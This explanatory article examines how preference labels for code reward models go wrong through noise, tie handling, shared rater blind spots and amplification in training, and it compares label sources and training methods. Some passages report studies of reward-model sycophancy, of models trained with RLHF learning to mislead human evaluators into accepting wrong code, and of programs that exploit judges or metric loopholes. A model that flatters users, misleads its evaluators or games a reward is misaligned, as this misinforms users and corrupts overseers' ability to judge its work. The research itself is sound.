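This quantity is the log-odds. It is zero when raters split evenly, about 1.4 when 80% choose A, and negative when most choose B.

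### Random mistakes

Suppose careful raters would choose the safe program 90% of the time, but random slips reverse a share e of their labels. The share favouring the safe program becomes

p′ = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

If raters accidentally reverse their choice with probability e, the distance between the safe program's expected share of the votes and one half is multiplied by 1 − 2e. This factor is positive when e is below one half, so the safe program keeps the higher score.

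| Labels reversed | Labels for the safe program | Learned difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 42% | −0.32 |

A small difference in reward can cause problems even when it favors the right program. Distinguishing a 58% preference from an even split takes roughly 150 labels, compared with about 17 for a 74% preference. If the reward model gives the unsafe program half a point for tidy formatting, that outweighs the safe program's lead of 0.32.

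Wrong labels also harm training against checkable answers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of noise, and performance was measurably worse when 20–30% of the labels were wrong. This kind of training uses no reward model, so the size of the effect may differ for methods that do.

Real mistakes are also unevenly spread. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a large collection of human judgments of chatbot answers, are noisy, and argues that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Any such estimate is debatable, because many of these judgments have no objective answer. But if raters reversed 30% of the labels on four-fifths of the pairs and 75% on the rest, the average would be 39%, and the reward model would learn the wrong answer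 for a fifth of the pairs even though the overall error rate is below one half.

### What happens to the ties?

The developers in CodePrefBench chose the secure program in about 47 pairs and the vulnerable one in about 7, and rated 153 pairs as ties. The Bradley-Terry formula has no outcome for a tie, so whoever trains the reward model has to decide how to handle them.

Settling each tie by a coin toss gives, on average, 123.5 labels for the secure program and 83.5 for the vulnerable one, so the learned difference is ln(123.5 / 83.5), or 0.39. Dropping the ties raises the learned difference to ln(47 / 7), or 1.90, but leaves only 54 of the 207 pairs.

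A third option, from *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), is to treat "about equal or unsure" as a separate outcome. Their model places a band around a score difference of zero, and a rater is most likely to declare a tie when the difference falls inside the band. Training estimates the band's width along with the scores. The last column below applies a simple version of this model to the developers' counts, with a separate symmetrical band for each property.

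| Property | Ties settled by coin toss | Ties dropped | Ties as a separate outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.72 | 2.57 | 1.96 |
| Efficiency | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| Security | 0.39 | 1.90 | 1.06 |

The treatment of ties hardly affects the weight the reward model gives to efficiency, but it determines the weight given to security. The same developer judgments lead the model to give security much less weight than efficiency if ties are settled by coin toss, and more if ties are dropped.

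Labelling ties by coin toss teaches the reward model that security is nearly irrelevant. Dropping the ties avoids this, but the remaining labels cover only flaws that the developers thought they recognised. If they consistently missed one kind of flaw, the reward model would get no examples of it. The figure of 1.90 is also imprecise because it depends on only seven wrong choices. The true value for similar pairs could plausibly be from 1.1 to 2.7.

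The third option uses every pair, but its result depends on the band. The band extends 2.29 points either side of zero for security and 0.28 for efficiency. Afsharrad and colleagues' method learns one set of thresholds for all the data, so it would treat many of the security ties as evidence that the programs were similar. With a shared band of 0.5 points, for example, the security figure would fall to about 0.3.

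All these figures assume that the programs in a pair differ mainly in the labelled property, and by the same amount in every pair. They are also based on majority votes, while many training sets use individual labels.

#### Removing the option to tie

An annotation form can also give raters no way to record a tie. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public Nvidia dataset with 8,857 human-labelled code pairs. The annotators had worked in software engineering, and their extra instructions for code included considering comments and coding style. They had to call one answer slightly better, better or much better than the other, unless they thought neither was valid.

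Three to five people judged each pair. Wang and colleagues averaged the three judgments that agreed most, rounded the result, and excluded pairs that scored zero from reward-model training. This removes many disagreements, but it can also make guesses look like agreement. Suppose nobody sees a difference, and each annotator picks one piece of code at random as "slightly better". Three annotators would all agree a quarter of the time, so a quarter of these pairs would enter the training set. With five annotators, at least three always agree, so every such pair would enter with a random label.

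How often the annotators guessed is unknown. Agreement on the final code labels is very high (0.897, where 1 is perfect), but Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the filtering. Annotators who overlook the same problems would also agree with each other.

### Mistakes that point the same way

Random labeling errors partly cancel out, but a bias that annotators share does not. Suppose annotators cannot see security differences and choose the shorter program 80% of the time, whether or not it is safe. The best-fitting reward model then gives short programs an extra 1.39 points and adds nothing for security. Collecting more labels of the same kind makes that estimate more precise but does not correct the bias.

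Further training then pursues brevity. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for the ideal result of this training:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly training pursues the reward. With β = 1, an extra 1.39 points makes each short program four times as likely relative to each long one. This invented example shows the effect on a model's output:

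| Kind of program | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Short and unsafe | 30% | 48% |
| Short and safe | 20% | 32% |
| Long and safe | 40% | 16% |
| Long and unsafe | 10% | 4% |
| **All unsafe programs** | **40%** | **52%** |

The unsafe share rises because 60% of the short programs are unsafe, compared with 20% of the long ones. Stronger training would push the share towards 60%, but no higher. If short and long programs were equally likely to be unsafe, favouring brevity would not change the share.

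A reward model may still learn to prefer unsafe code even if some annotators notice the flaw. If 21% of annotators noticed it and chose the safe program, while the rest chose the shorter program 80% of the time, a short unsafe program would beat a long safe one in 63% of comparisons. The reward model would score the unsafe program 0.54 points higher.

Even a slight bias in the labels can become a larger one in the model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which examines how raters' circumstances affect their choices, considers a shift from a 50% to a 53% preference. This shift adds only 0.12 to the reward difference, but with β = 10 it would more than triple the odds of the favoured answer.

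However, raters can prefer unsafe code in most pairs without teaching the reward model to favour it overall. Shapira and colleagues prove that, when the formula fits the raters' choices exactly, the model's overall preference depends on the average log-odds of those choices. Suppose raters choose the unsafe program 60% of the time in four-fifths of the pairs, but in the rest a blatant flaw leads 95% of them to choose the safe one. The average log-odds then favour the safe program by about 0.26. A few obvious flaws can therefore outweigh a mild preference for short code, at least when training pressure is weak.

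### What do reward models pick up from human labels?

Most of the direct evidence comes from chatbots. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For each question, they compared the scores of 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they picked the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large samples, sycophancy increased on these questions and decreased on the others, as their theory predicted.

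Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for such tastes without specifying them in advance. They trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between paired answers, used a language model to describe each difference, and estimated its link to human choices after adjusting for length. In votes from Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, while refusing a request lowered it by 31 points. Many of those refusals were appropriate responses to harmful requests.

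The researchers then tested whether a reward model learned this dislike of refusals. A model trained on the original votes chose the right answer on 8.9% of safety questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing. After the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed the dislike most strongly, accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on other tests. This is strong evidence that a reward model can learn a systematic error from human labels.

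In another dataset, answers that mentioned environmental sustainability did much worse, apparently because the topic was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model could wrongly learn to penalise mentions of sustainability everywhere. It could plausibly make a similar mistake with code, since checks on user input are unnecessary in a private script but essential in a public web service. Movva and colleagues did not test this because they removed most coding questions from their data.

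#### Evidence from code

Paul and colleagues trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter reward model on code preferences for one quality at a time, then tested each version on all the qualities:

| Code preferences used | Correctness | Execution efficiency | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 90.3% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
| Readability and maintainability only | 76.6% | 60.2% | 67.7% |
| Execution efficiency only | 74.9% | 82.7% | 69.3% |
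| Security only | 78.7% | 60.1% | 87.3% |
| All five qualities | 91.8% | 83.7% | 93.3% |

The version trained on readability still chose the more secure program about two-thirds of the time, about 20 percentage points below the version trained on security. Training on readability therefore did not make the model prefer insecure code, as the invented brevity example might suggest it would. Labels that ignore a property seem more likely to leave the reward model weak at judging that property than to make it favor flawed code, unless the flaw tends to come with something the raters like.

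These preferences came mainly from code changes and existing datasets, not from annotators comparing two programs. All the versions were first trained on general human preferences, and may have learned something about security from them.

Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward provides a less controlled comparison. It was probably trained on the HelpSteer3 labels, since Wang and colleagues built their best reward models on the same base model. In Paul and colleagues' tests, it scored 88.8% on correctness, 73.3% on security and 61.3% on execution efficiency. On 173 security pairs from CodePrefBench, it scored only 60.1%.

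This doesn't show that human labels caused the weakness, because AceCodeRM-32B, which learned from pairs of good and bad programs, scored 52.0% on the same security pairs. Both models may simply have seen too few examples in which the label depended on security.

### What happens when training pushes hard on an imperfect reward?

A reward model can be good at choosing the better of two programs and still guide training poorly, because training searches through many programs for the highest scores. Paul and colleagues tested this by having reward models rank 40 solutions to each of a set of programming-contest problems. Athene-RM-70B had chosen the correct program in 87.7% of their correctness pairs, but its rankings of the 40 solutions had almost no relation to the test results. The median correlations were −0.06 for C++, −0.02 for Java and 0.13 for Python. Their own largest reward model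 reached about 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

They also used pairs of correct and incorrect programs that other researchers had altered to try to fool a judge. Athene-RM-70B chose the correct program 52–54% of the time, close to guessing, while Paul and colleagues' largest model did so 81–83% of the time. A code-writing model trained with Athene-RM-70B as its reward model could earn high scores by using such tricks, although these tests did not include this training.

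Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that human evaluators accepted wrong programs more often after the model writing them was trained on a stand-in for human approval.

### Have human labels made any released model less secure?

There is evidence that developers miss security differences, that reward models can inherit systematic errors, and that further training can amplify those errors. Nobody has followed a security error in human code labels through all of these steps to a released model.

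Comparing released models can't show what a model learns from bad labels, because the models also differ in their training data, size and use of automatic tests. Kadam found better security among more capable models, but other improvements in their training could hide the harm from bad labels.

A direct experiment would train two copies of the same model on the same pairs of programs, one using developers' choices as labels and the other using labels checked for security. Researchers would then attack the programs each copy wrote. To separate the effect of missed flaws from that of ties, they would also need to train versions with the ties dropped and with the ties broken at random.

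## Which labels should be used for which property?

The best source for a label depends on the property. To find out which of two short functions does less work, using an instruction counter takes far less effort than asking three developers, but no tool can measure whether a colleague will understand the code next year.

### Better labels from people

Raters can judge one quality at a time instead of choosing the better program overall. In code review, telling people to look for security problems raised their odds of finding a flaw about eightfold. Naming the quality also helps reward models, though much less. Paul and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model with prompts that mostly named a single quality, and it chose the better program in 89.8% of their test pairs. It scored 88.2% when the prompt listed all five qualities, and a version trained without any criteria scored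 87.9%.

Even when a form asks about security, raters have to work out what to look for. The form could ask whether someone who controls the input could make either program run a command or open a file it shouldn't. That question might have drawn attention to the flaw in the process-lookup pair, but it wouldn't have helped with SHA-1, which a rater has to recognise or look up.

Specialists recognise more of these flaws, but their time is expensive. One way to save it is to send them only the pairs that generalists can't separate. In CodePrefBench, that would be 19% of the correctness pairs and 11% of the efficiency pairs, but 74% of the security pairs. For security, it makes more sense to run a scanner first and ask specialists to check a sample of its results, including pairs where it found no difference.

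Forms should also offer separate answers for "the programs are equal" and "I can't tell". The first is evidence that the two programs deserve similar scores, while the second means the pair needs another rater or a test.

Letting annotators run the code helps them notice faults that appear on the screen, as the votes on web pages and games showed. To judge speed, they would also need a demanding input, and a computer might as well time the code on that input instead.

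### When do more annotators help?

Suppose each rater picks the better program 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority of three raters is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

Three raters therefore reach 78%. But raters can also average 70% because they share a blind spot. Suppose each rater is right 90% of the time on three-quarters of the pairs, but only 10% of the time on the rest, which contain a flaw that few people recognise. Extra raters then help much less:

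| Raters per pair | Majority correct, unrelated mistakes | Majority correct, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 73.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 74.6% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 74.9% |

With the blind spot, adding raters cannot raise the majority vote's accuracy above 75%. Agreement also becomes misleading, because three raters would unanimously choose the wrong program in 73% (0.9³) of the pairs with the unfamiliar flaw.

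A labelling team can check whether raters tend to get the same pairs wrong by including some pairs with known answers. If the mistakes are spread evenly across pairs, more raters will help. If raters keep getting the same pairs wrong, the team needs better instructions, different raters or a test.

### Labels from running the code

Tests are the obvious source of correctness labels, but many programming tasks have no tests. In *CodeDPO* (2024), a model writes both the programs and the tests, and an algorithm ranks the programs by how they perform on the tests. The paper reports that this method improved correctness and efficiency on five benchmarks without help from a stronger model.

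Ranking programs and tests against each other can go wrong, however. Yin, Ni and Yang (2026), in *Aligning with Human Coding Preferences for Improving Code Generation*, the published version of their 2025 study, use a similar algorithm for their correctness labels. A program's score rises when it passes heavily weighted tests, and a test gains weight when high-scoring programs fail it. This invented example shows how a faulty test could mislead the algorithm:

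| Program | Easy test | Good test | Faulty test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| B (correct) | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| C (wrong) | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Each program passes two tests, so they start tied. Two programs fail the faulty test and only one fails the good test, so the faulty test gains more weight and program C ranks first. A few more good tests would prevent this. Paul and colleagues warn that methods relying on this kind of circular agreement often produce brittle or incorrect tests when models write them.

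#### Adding speed to the labels

*Code-Optimise* (Gee, Gritta and colleagues, 2024) used existing tests and also measured running time. Four models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, each wrote 100 solutions to each of 384 training problems. The researchers ran every solution 50 times, and repeated this if the standard deviation of its running times was more than 10% of the mean. They then trained each model by direct preference optimization on pairs of passing and failing solutions, pairs of fast and slow solutions, or both.

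All three kinds of training made the models write correct programs more often. Training that included the fast–slow pairs also reduced running time by up to 6% on problems like those used in training, and by up to 3% on HumanEval. Models trained only on passing and failing programs tended to write slightly slower code. Using both kinds of pairs improved both correctness and speed, but it wasn't the best choice for either.

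These labels don't cover the hardest problems, because a problem needed at least two passing solutions and one failing solution. The smallest model met this condition on only 183 of the 384 problems. The trained models also wrote programs up to 48% shorter, partly because they left out comments and test calls. Leaving out test calls can save time without improving the algorithm. Leaving out comments may make the code harder to read, but Gee and colleagues didn't measure readability.

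#### Using speed as a reward

Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, reward speed directly during reinforcement learning. Their benchmark has tasks in six languages, each with a simple baseline program and a faster one written by an expert. The reward for a new program depends on how far it gets:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No usable program | −0.05 |
| Program doesn't compile | 0 |
| Program doesn't run successfully | 0.05 |
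| Program runs but gives a wrong answer | 0.10 |
| Program is correct | At least 0.15, and more if it is fast |

For correct programs, the main part of the reward is the share of the gap between the baseline and the expert program that the new program closes:

share of gap closed = (baseline time − new time) / (baseline time − expert time)

Suppose the baseline takes 10 seconds, the expert's program 2 seconds and the new program 4 seconds. The new program scores 0.75 for closing 6 of the 8 seconds between the baseline and the expert's program. It also gets a bonus of 0.16 for beating the baseline, for a total of 0.91. If it matched the expert's program, it would score 1 for closing the whole gap and get a further bonus of 0.10, for a total of 1.26. A wrong program can't score more than 0.10, however fast it is.

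Jing and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-32B with this reward and with simpler ones, then tested each version on 306 new tasks. In the last column, an incorrect program counts as closing none of the gap.

| Training | Correct | Correct and faster than baseline | Average share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| Reward for correctness only | 50.0% | 31.7% | 29.0% |
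| Reward for running time only | 37.9% | 31.7% | 24.7% |
| Full reward | 54.6% | 46.4% | 38.6% |
| Full reward, GPT-5.4 in place of the expert | 50.3% | 42.8% | 36.5% |

The full reward made code faster with no apparent loss of correctness. It beat the baseline more often than the correctness-only version did, and the 14.7-point difference is too large to explain by the choice of test tasks. Its 4.6-point lead in correctness could easily be chance.

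Chance differences between training runs also seem to have affected the results. Removing the bonus for beating the baseline lowered the share of correct programs from 54.6% to 40.5%, a surprisingly large drop for a minor change. Repeated runs would show how much of each difference comes from the reward. On a different benchmark, the trained model's programs were only 3.9% faster than the original model's on problems both had solved, and correctness hardly changed.

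The version that used GPT-5.4's programs did nearly as well as the one that used the experts' programs. Jing and colleagues used a program from GPT-5.4 as the target only if it had passed the tests, and they measured its speed. A model can therefore supply useful examples even when nobody trusts it to judge them.

### Rewards for secure code

As the results for SafeCoder suggest, a reward for security has to work alongside a test of whether the program does its job.

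In *SecCodePRM*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026) trained a process reward model, which scores code piece by piece while another model writes it. Many of their labels come from vulnerable functions paired with their repaired versions. They split each function into short blocks and labelled the blocks that the repair changed as vulnerable and the rest as secure. Other labels come from static analysers and human experts.

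Yu and colleagues tested the reward model by having it choose among several candidate programs, rather than using it to train the code-writing model. On CWEval, which tests whether programs both work and resist attack, they report that this raised the share of working programs by 11.1% and the share of working, secure programs by 13.0%. The gains are similar, so much of the security improvement may have come from choosing programs that worked.

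The choices didn't reduce correctness on general programming problems. When a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the code, 55.2% of first-choice programs were correct, compared with 53.2% of the programs to which the model assigned the highest probability. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 41.5% and 40.5%.

Labels based on repairs also contain errors. A developer may tidy up harmless lines while fixing a flaw, and this method would mark those lines as vulnerable. Yu and colleagues also found two popular datasets in which vulnerable examples could be three times as long as secure ones on average. They left those datasets out because a model could have learned to treat long code as dangerous. Their reward model's accuracy at recognising vulnerable code was 97% on one benchmark and 72% on another, so a good result on one benchmark isn't enough to trust its labels on other code.

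### Labels from code history and other models

Most code comes without tests or a harness for measuring speed. Liu and colleagues developed CodeFavor to cover more of this code. It trains judges on pairs of code samples that a language model has labelled, and it makes these pairs in two ways.

**Rewriting commits.** The researchers gave Llama-3-70B the old code, the new code and the developer's description of each change. The model did the following:

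1. It explained what had changed.
2. It decided whether the change clearly improved the code, and discarded the commit if not.
3. It wrote an instruction, a criterion and simplified versions of both programs, with the newer one as the preferred choice.

In one example, a developer had replaced file-type names such as `'image/png'` with named constants. The model classified the change as an improvement in maintainability and wrote a pair with that as the criterion. The method produced 20,641 pairs from 22,469 Python commits.

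**Revising a weaker model's code.** Llama-3-8B wrote answers to 50,661 programming instructions. The larger Llama-3-70B then reviewed each answer and, if it found a significant weakness, named a criterion and wrote a better version. This produced 41,595 pairs. In one pair, the larger model replaced a word-counting loop with Python's `Counter`.

Liu and colleagues used the pairs to train four small models as judges. These are the results for the versions that explain their choices:

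| Judge | Correctness, before → after | Efficiency, before → after | Security, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | 51.4% → 58.8% | 69.7% → 77.8% | 82.9% → 96.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.4% → 57.0% | 75.1% → 78.7% | 52.7% → 96.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.5% → 58.2% | 71.9% → 75.0% | 90.3% → 98.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.5% → 57.1% | 66.6% → 77.3% | 78.5% → 90.3% |

Training raised the four judges' average scores by between 9.3% and 28.8% of their starting values. Gemma gained the most, and more than four-fifths of its gain came from security, where it had called almost every pair a tie before training. All four judges ended up slightly better at correctness than Llama-3-70B (55.7%), which had produced their training labels, but remained far below the developers' 84.9%.

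A version of Mistral Nemo that answers with a single letter scored higher on efficiency after training on pairs from commits (79.3%) than on pairs from revisions (70.5%), but higher on correctness after training on revisions (59.8%) than on commits (54.5%). Training on both sets gave the best correctness score (63.0%) but the worst efficiency score (68.8%), so adding labels can improve a judge on one property while weakening it on another.

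The trained judges are very cheap to run. By the paper's estimates, the single-letter version of Mistral Nemo costs about 0.005 cents per pair, one thirty-fourth as much as Llama-3-70B. The training pairs were also cheap to make. If writing a pair cost about as much as judging one with Llama-3-70B, processing all the commits and instructions would have cost around $130. The real cost was probably higher because writing programs takes more text, but still tiny compared with the roughly $380,000 for human labels.

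#### A larger collection of commits

Paul and colleagues trained their reward models on Themis-CodePreference, a collection of more than 350,000 pairs. It combines commits, solutions to programming contests, and model-written answers into which the researchers inserted bugs.

They filtered the commits more strictly than Liu and colleagues. Each commit had to belong to a change that maintainers had merged and no one had later reversed. The project needed at least 15 stars on GitHub, five contributors and ten reported issues. Several models also had to agree that the commit had a single clear purpose, such as improving speed.

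The largest reward model trained on this collection, with 32 billion parameters, chose the better program in 94.3% of correctness pairs, 85.0% of execution-efficiency pairs, 94.6% of security pairs and 87.6% of readability pairs. Athene-RM-70B, one of the strongest earlier reward models, scored 87.7%, 67.1%, 78.3% and 75.5%, respectively.

### What errors do these labels inherit?

Both collections assume that newer code is usually better. Liu and colleagues illustrate their filter with a commit that suggests how this can fail. The old code crashed if an optional package was missing. The new code catches the error and stores `e.message`, but Python 3 exceptions have no `message` attribute, so it would crash too. Llama-3-70B wrongly predicted that the program would keep running. It discarded the commit as too minor, so the mistake did no harm, but it might have kept a larger change with the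 same kind of fault.

The stricter filters used by Paul and colleagues mainly check what a developer was trying to do, not whether the change worked. About 78% of the security pairs and 91% of the readability pairs in their benchmark come from commits collected in much the same way as the training data, so testing a reward model on them can hide mislabelled pairs. If developers often mistake one kind of change for an improvement, a model that learned this mistake would score higher. The efficiency result is more convincing, because more than 80% of the efficiency pairs come from datasets in which researchers had measured the programs' speed.

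Labels also inherit the labelling model's weaknesses. When Llama-3-8B both wrote and revised the programs for CodeFavor, the resulting judge's efficiency score fell from 70.5% to 58.8% and its security score from 95.7% to 87.0%, while its correctness score fell by less than one point. A weak model may overlook slow or insecure code in its own answers, or revise it without improving it.

Sivapiran and Uddin found that training on model-made pairs carries more risk for correctness than for style. They made separate sets of pairs for functional tasks, which they define to include speed, and for qualities such as readability. For models not trained to follow instructions, the change on functional tasks ranged from a 42% improvement to a 40% decline. Models trained to follow instructions improved in only about half of the tests, by an average of 4.9% on functional tasks and 10.6% on the others.

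Checking a random sample is an easy way to estimate how common these errors are. If 20 of 200 pairs have the wrong label, the overall error rate is probably between 7% and 15%. For speed, the check can consist of timing both programs. For security, it should include trying to attack the program labeled secure.

### Should a model copy the better program or compare the two?

There are two common ways to train on these labels. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate only the preferred program. Direct preference optimization uses both programs and trains the model to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

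Yin and colleagues explain why this matters with an example. Suppose a model writes program A 30% of the time, B 20% and C 50%, and the only label marks A as better than B. Perfect imitation would make the model write A every time. Preference training could reach its goal with a model that never writes B, but writes A 20% of the time and C 80%. This would be useful if C is a faster program that nobody has labelled, but harmful if C is wrong.

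They therefore expected imitation to be enough for the first three goals in the table below, where they consider the best solution verifiable. They expected preference training after imitation to help with the other three. They tested this on six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each row except security shows the share of problems for which at least one of five attempts worked and had the desired quality, averaged over the six models. The security row shows the average share of programs that passed a security scan.

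| Goal | Original | Imitation | Preference training | Imitation, then preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 12.3% | 16.9% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| Security | 73.0% | 86.8% | 74.6% | 87.0% |
| No code smells | 10.8% | 14.5% | 11.5% | 13.6% |
| Efficiency | 10.5% | 12.8% | 10.9% | 12.5% |
| Low complexity | 4.8% | 15.1% | 9.3% | 14.1% |
| Conciseness | 8.0% | 11.6% | 9.1% | 12.0% |

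The results support imitation for the first three goals. Of the other three, preference training improved only conciseness on average, so the case for adding it is weaker than the paper suggests. It made *working* programs more likely to be efficient (86.2%, compared with 83.6% after imitation alone), but the models solved fewer problems, which cancelled out the gain.

Yin and colleagues also propose a method that shifts gradually from imitation to preference training. It raised the efficiency figure to 13.4%, but its correctness figure of 15.5% was lower than with imitation alone.

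Imitation never uses the rejected program, so a team that plans to train by imitation should spend its effort on checking that the preferred program is good in itself, not just better than a poor alternative.

### Matching labels to properties

Human labels are hardest to replace for readability, though tools can measure parts of it. Yin and colleagues asked ten engineers with at least five years' experience to compare 702 pairs of programs, with each question about either complexity or conciseness. Two engineers judged each pair, and their agreement was 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Experts in the earlier study who judged which program they would use in daily work agreed much less, which suggests that a narrow question makes human labels more consistent.

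The engineers' verdicts on complexity matched a standard complexity measure 94.6% of the time, and their verdicts on conciseness matched a simple count of the code's length 96.0% of the time. These figures overstate the agreement, because the engineers preferred the same side in about 90% of the complexity pairs and 86% of the conciseness pairs. Corrected for chance, the agreement is about 0.68 for complexity and 0.83 for conciseness.

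The complexity measure also has a loophole. Any function should score at least 1, but the preferred programs in Yin and colleagues' training data average 0.55, probably because the tool scores only functions and gives zero to programs that have none. A model trained on these labels could therefore learn to stop dividing its code into functions, which would make longer programs harder to read.

A reward model trained on several qualities is a practical substitute for the measurements in this table when nobody can run the code, if someone checks a sample of the model's choices.

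| Property | Primary label source | Cross-check | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Tests with many varied inputs | A current model judge, with a developer examining disagreements | Tests miss some bugs, and faulty tests reject correct code |
| Efficiency | Instruction counts or repeated timing of correct programs on demanding inputs | Other input sizes and a second machine | The faster program can depend on the input |
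| Security | Attack tests combined with functional tests, or a scanner if the code can't run | Specialists reviewing a sample, including pairs with no reported difference | Tests and scanners cover only the flaws their makers considered |
| Readability | Several developers answering one specific question | Complexity and style measures | Developers' tastes differ, and models can exploit simple measures |
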